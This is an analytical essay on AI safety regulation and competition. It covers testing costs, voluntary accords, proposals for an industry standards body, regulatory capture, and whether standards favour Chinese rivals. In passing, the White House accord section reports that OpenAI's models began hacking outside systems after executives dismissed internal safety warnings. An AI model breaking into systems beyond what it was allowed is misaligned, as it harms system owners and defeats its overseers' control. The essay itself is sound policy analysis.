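*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimated that a high-quality set of safety tests would cost about $235,000. That was 0.12% of the $191 million Google reportedly spent on training Gemini, and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4. Wilson, who worked for the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, concluded that testing was too cheap to slow innovation.

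Wilson's estimate is rough and now old. Testers in 2026 have to examine agents that work for hours at a time, and often check what an agent did as well as what it wrote. The estimate also leaves out the cost of fixing a model that fails, which may involve retraining it, adding monitoring and testing it again. OpenAI's extra monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in took about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, far more than a fraction of a percent.

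Even so, Wilson is probably right that the direct cost of testing isn't what makes companies rush. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 million of profit a day. Waiting 20 working days, or four weeks, would then cost $140 million, about 600 times Wilson's estimate for the tests. A developer could willingly pay for testing and still fight hard against a minimum testing period.

A common rule would make delays less harmful to companies, because they would lose fewer customers to rivals, but not to the people who would have used the model.

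### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September, covers most of the leading American developers. Mascellino lists the four layers of control that it asks for:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
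3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted sooner, if its members were willing to overrule the executives.

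The accord creates no legal duties or penalties, though it mentions that governments might later turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop or release models, so *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that it would not slow the race. The biggest American rivals all accepted the same terms. This meets one condition of the argument that safety standards can be a competitive advantage. But no model has to pass anything before release, so a company can't win customers by passing first.

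### Calls to slow down together

Company heads asked for further measures in the autumn. In a September essay, Amodei called for developers to build the most capable models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI's leaders proposed common safety standards in November.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring the pace partly by models' "loss." Early in training, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

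Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a company could presumably stay within its limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much more capable. Each developer would also adopt the limits individually, so a rival that declined could exceed them.

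Rivals would find such promises easier to believe if outsiders could check them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the outside evaluators Amodei promised will come from several organisations and report incidents. In September, Elon Musk proposed that developers test one another's models before release, including those of three or four leading Chinese companies. A competitor would have good reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them.

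Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the call leaves out some of the competitors whose behaviour matters most.

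### Who could bind every competitor?

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

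FINRA works because brokers can't avoid it. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, and that FINRA can suspend or expel firms that break its rules. More than 3,000 firms compete fiercely under those rules, and none can gain by staying outside. Every major AI developer except xAI had joined a similar industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, by April 2026, but membership is voluntary and the forum has no legal authority.

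Thomas wants Congress to require developers above a certain size to join the body, with a government agency approving its rules. The body could set minimum testing periods, block a model that did badly on a test for biological risk, and suspend a model whose maker had skipped the process. It could update its tests immediately, though the agency could reverse the changes. Companies that agreed among themselves to release models later might break competition law, and a statute would also remove that risk.

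An AI version would probably have only about a dozen members, each with a seat on its board. Thomas thinks a small membership would make the companies easier to watch, but accepts that it would also concentrate power, and so wants independent directors and a government agency willing to intervene. Even with those safeguards, companies would help decide when a rival's model was safe enough to sell. A company that had fallen behind could argue for more testing for reasons that had little to do with safety.

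A California bill, SB 813, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they let licensed private organisations verify their models. Like Ball's proposal, it could reward companies for safety work, but a company in a hurry could decline verification.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require frontier developers to involve outside evaluators in their development work. OpenAI supports it. The bill would bind rivals that don't join a voluntary scheme, but involving evaluators doesn't require waiting for their approval. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. Bogen also wants common ways of measuring risk and a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find.

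At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically stop the release of a model that had not passed independent tests, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). A company might reasonably refuse to let an unknown test block a release, but that refusal is harder to reconcile with a call for strict common standards.

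Another proposal, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, would set up a federal framework and override state laws on AI model development for three years. That could leave developers with fewer rules, at least for a time. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not formally introduced it. One national rule would bind competitors more evenly than differing state laws, but that would help only if the national rule were at least as demanding.

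### Has anyone gained by complying first?

Under the Western rules, a developer has little to gain by complying early. New York will publish a list of registered developers, but every large company has the same deadline and will presumably be on it. Signing the EU's code made it easier for a company to show it was following the law, but Meta could refuse to sign and keep selling in Europe. The accord's six signatories all signed on the same day.

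China is a better example, because a company there needs clearance before it can open a chatbot to the public. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not make it generally available until 31 August, when the first group of companies got permission. Ernie Bot immediately topped Apple's chart of free apps in China, and Baidu said it answered more than 33 million questions on its first day. Alibaba could not open its own chatbot to everyone until mid-September.

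Baidu gained users more than sales, because the app was free. Much of the excitement also came from the five-month wait and from ChatGPT not being officially available in China. ByteDance was in the same first group, and by 2024 its Doubao chatbot had overtaken Ernie Bot in users.

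## Do standards favour large firms or unregulated rivals abroad?

A firm that passes a compulsory test first gains because its rivals can't sell yet. A slower rival of about the same size enters the market a few months later, but a start-up that can't afford the tests may never enter. Some critics therefore accept that a binding standard changes what companies compete over, but object to who wins. They expect the largest companies to win at home, and companies outside the standard's reach, above all in China, to win internationally.

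### How a rule can benefit the firms it binds

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and that it mostly works in their favour, a pattern economists call regulatory capture. Suppose a rule earns five companies $20 million each and costs 100 million customers a dollar each. The companies will pay lobbyists to get the rule, while no customer has much reason even to find out about it.

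Regulation can favour an industry's existing firms by restricting who may enter it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Suppose a safety standard costs every AI company $10 million a year, regardless of size, and a subscription sells for $200 a year. Each company then needs the revenue from 50,000 subscriptions to cover the standard, which is a larger share of a small company's sales than of a large one's.

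| | Subscriptions | Compliance cost per subscription | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 10 million | $1 | 0.5% |
| Small company | 100,000 | $100 | 50% |

The small company will probably leave the market. If the large company can then charge $202 without losing customers, it takes in an extra $20 million and ends up $10 million better off than before the rule. The large company may also have made its product safer, so we can infer little about a company's motives from its support for a standard.

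### The case against an FDA for AI

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering whether to require advanced AI models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House soon softened the remark. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replies that large companies can hire lawyers and lobbyists and survive a long wait for approval, but start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't.

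The essay also criticises the incentives of officials, who are blamed for approving a harmful drug but rarely for the deaths of patients waiting for a good one. Propranolol, a heart drug, reached America three years after Europe, and the essay cites estimates that delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. The objection about incentives is strong and would apply to any approval body. The comparison of timescales is weaker, because AI testing is much faster than drug trials.

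A separate objection is legal. AI models produce speech, so American courts might treat compulsory approval as an unconstitutional restraint on it.

The history of drug regulation supports the worry about small firms. In a 1990 study, the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA regulation badly damaged research at smaller American drug companies. As Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts, larger companies' research suffered less, and the sales they gained from weaker competition outweighed the loss.

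### Are AI companies asking for a barrier?

Amodei's November essay proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies. It also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

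A company may have to pay for safety tests on each of its models. At Wilson's 2024 estimate of $235,000 for a set of tests, a firm that sells 200 custom models would pay $47 million, 200 times as much as a laboratory with one model. This depends on whether the rule treats an adapted model as a new one, and aircraft regulators face the same question with modified aircraft.

Other critics favour regulation but distrust the companies asking for it. Karpf points out that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and was preparing to go public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Companies that agree to release models less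 often can spend less on training and sell their existing models for longer, whether or not the agreement makes anyone safer.

In an exchange on X that summer, Amodei responded to accusations of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main requirements, and Anthropic has asked for stricter tests of frontier models than of less capable ones.

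A threshold like this addresses much of the complaint about fixed costs. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the $10 million in the example is only 2%. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before it had many customers. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates worry about smaller models that people can download and alter, leaving few safeguards in place.

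Amodei argued on X that slowing the best models would hurt the leading companies' business and help their challengers, but wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Both can be true if the leaders keep their positions relative to one another but lose some of their lead over the companies behind them. Challengers that caught up would presumably face the same limits, so they would have trouble overtaking the leaders.

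### Would fewer companies race less?

A barrier to entry might make AI safer, since economists' models usually predict that more competitors make a race more dangerous. But much depends on which companies the barrier keeps out. The small firms that can't afford compliance are mostly far from the frontier, so losing them would weaken competition on price and in custom products without slowing the leaders much. A company with few competitors can also rush. Boeing had only one large rival, and still rushed the 737 MAX when that rival was about to take a major customer.

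A standard strict enough to keep out potential frontier developers would involve a trade-off. A regulator can watch three companies more closely than ten, and three may find it easier to trust one another. But they could also charge more, and their customers would have fewer alternatives if one of them behaved badly. They would also have more political influence over their regulator, which makes capture more likely.

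Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the companies with the most computing power can build the best models. If so, testing costs add little to the barrier new companies already face. A long wait for approval could still raise that barrier a lot, since a new company would have to pay for its computers for months before earning anything from the model.

SB 53 offers one way to test the objection that standards favour large firms. If compliance is a heavy burden, we would expect companies to keep their revenue just below the law's $500 million threshold, or to sell themselves to larger companies before they reach it. If large developers want a barrier to smaller rivals, we would expect them to lobby for a lower threshold. But SB 53 is a disclosure rule, so the effects of an approval rule need separate evidence. The most useful evidence would be how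 many new developers reach the market after an approval rule begins, and whether the regulator treats similar models from large and small companies alike.

### The China objection

In 2025 the Republican senator Ted Cruz said that America would beat China by outracing it in innovation, not by saddling developers with "European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many similar statements, including OpenAI's warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". When AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump responded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (see Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, 2026). In the two-firm game, an American standard would bind only one firm, leaving its rival free to skip the tests.

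Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, points out that the argument assumes that a lead won by deregulating will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

How much a rule shortens a country's lead depends on what it delays. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and a new rule adds three months of testing before each release. The Americans can train their next model during testing, so the delay doesn't grow from one release to the next, and their lead falls to three months and stays there.

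Amodei's proposed wait could cause a longer delay, because it would stop a company from using one model to build the next. Over four generations of models, waits of 60 to 90 days could add up to 8 to 12 months, more than the lead in this example. The China objection is therefore much stronger against limits on development than against tests before sale.

### Can a country make foreign developers comply?

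A country can require foreign companies to meet its standard before they sell there. If the market is large, they may find it cheaper to meet the standard everywhere than to make two versions of their product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European form of this the Brussels effect.

China also makes foreign companies follow its rules. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that Apple has added a page where developers can submit declarations about generative AI in apps they distribute in mainland China. But the filing covers only the Chinese market, so it gives developers no reason to change what they sell elsewhere.

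AI companies can often separate their markets in this way. Meta's licence kept its image-reading models from EU users, and a Chinese developer could sell a tested model in America and an untested one in China. Some Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone can then download and run the model, so a ban on sales is hard to enforce. A rule about market access also wouldn't cover models that a foreign army or intelligence agency builds for itself, which are a large part of what American politicians fear.

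### How long does a lead last?

Abiri argues that leads in AI are too short to be worth giving up safety for. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in the 13 months to early 2025. The argument doesn't fully answer the objection about rivals abroad, because a three-month delay can more easily erase a short lead.

China's rules for public chatbots were in force throughout those 13 months, and its developers still closed most of the gap. An approval rule evidently doesn't stop a country from catching up. It's less clear whether such a rule would stop a country from staying ahead, since Chinese developers could learn from the American models ahead of them.

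Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown would take less from the American lead because Chinese developers depend on American work. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and might also steal American algorithms or models. If American companies slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy. In the six-month example, if the rule also held Chinese developers back by two months, the American lead would fall to five months instead of three.

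Anthropic attributes the lead of the United States and its allies mainly to computing power, which a testing rule wouldn't take away. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to restrain China. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

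That combination may be hard to negotiate. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual agreement.

### What China requires before release

The objection that standards favour Chinese rivals is weaker if China has its own reasons to regulate. Its Interim Measures of July 2023 require generative AI services for the public to undergo security assessments, register their algorithms and respect "core socialist values". They don't apply to models that a company only develops or uses internally.

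A technical standard from 2024 explains how to do the assessment. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Much of the test concerns political and illegal content, so a model that is good at breaking into computers could still pass.

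International competition seems to have softened these rules. Abiri notes that the final version, which Reuters found "far less onerous", dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and an accuracy requirement that companies could hardly have met. This is some evidence that governments are racing each other, as companies are.

China has since paid more attention to the dangers that worry American developers. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, added the risk of losing control of AI. Officials also plan a law covering AI's full life cycle. Thorbecke suggests a selfish motive. A government preoccupied with control has little reason to tolerate machines that could threaten that control, so this motive may be more dependable than a diplomatic promise.

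### Chinese developers' safety work in 2026

Published safety work was rare until recently. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, in which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Several Chinese companies then did more within a few weeks:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
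- DeepSeek had outsiders examine whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro model.
- Moonshot made its Kimi K3.1 Pro model weaker at cyber tasks.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and did not publish the weights of the more powerful version.

On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy for deciding when to release a model's weights. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the company tests such models without the safeguards that run on its own servers, because those safeguards aren't released with the weights. It gives each model separate grades for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

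| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest model with public weights | Pass the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and evidence that the remaining risk is well below the company's limit |

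The tiers depend on what competitors have already released. If a rival publishes the weights of a stronger model, a DeepSeek model in L2 can drop to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. One reckless release could therefore loosen the policy, as with OpenAI's clause about careless rivals.

DeepSeek writes and enforces this policy itself, and 刘 cautions that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. The policy would be much better evidence against the China objection if DeepSeek held back a model that would have beaten its rivals.

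Anthropic's six-week postponement could help show how much Chinese developers depend on American progress. If they gain about six weeks on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues' reply is weak, and if they gain much less, it is stronger. However, the effect of one short delay at one company may be too small to measure. A Chinese developer that improved its safeguards to win foreign customers and then used them at home would support the reply about market access.
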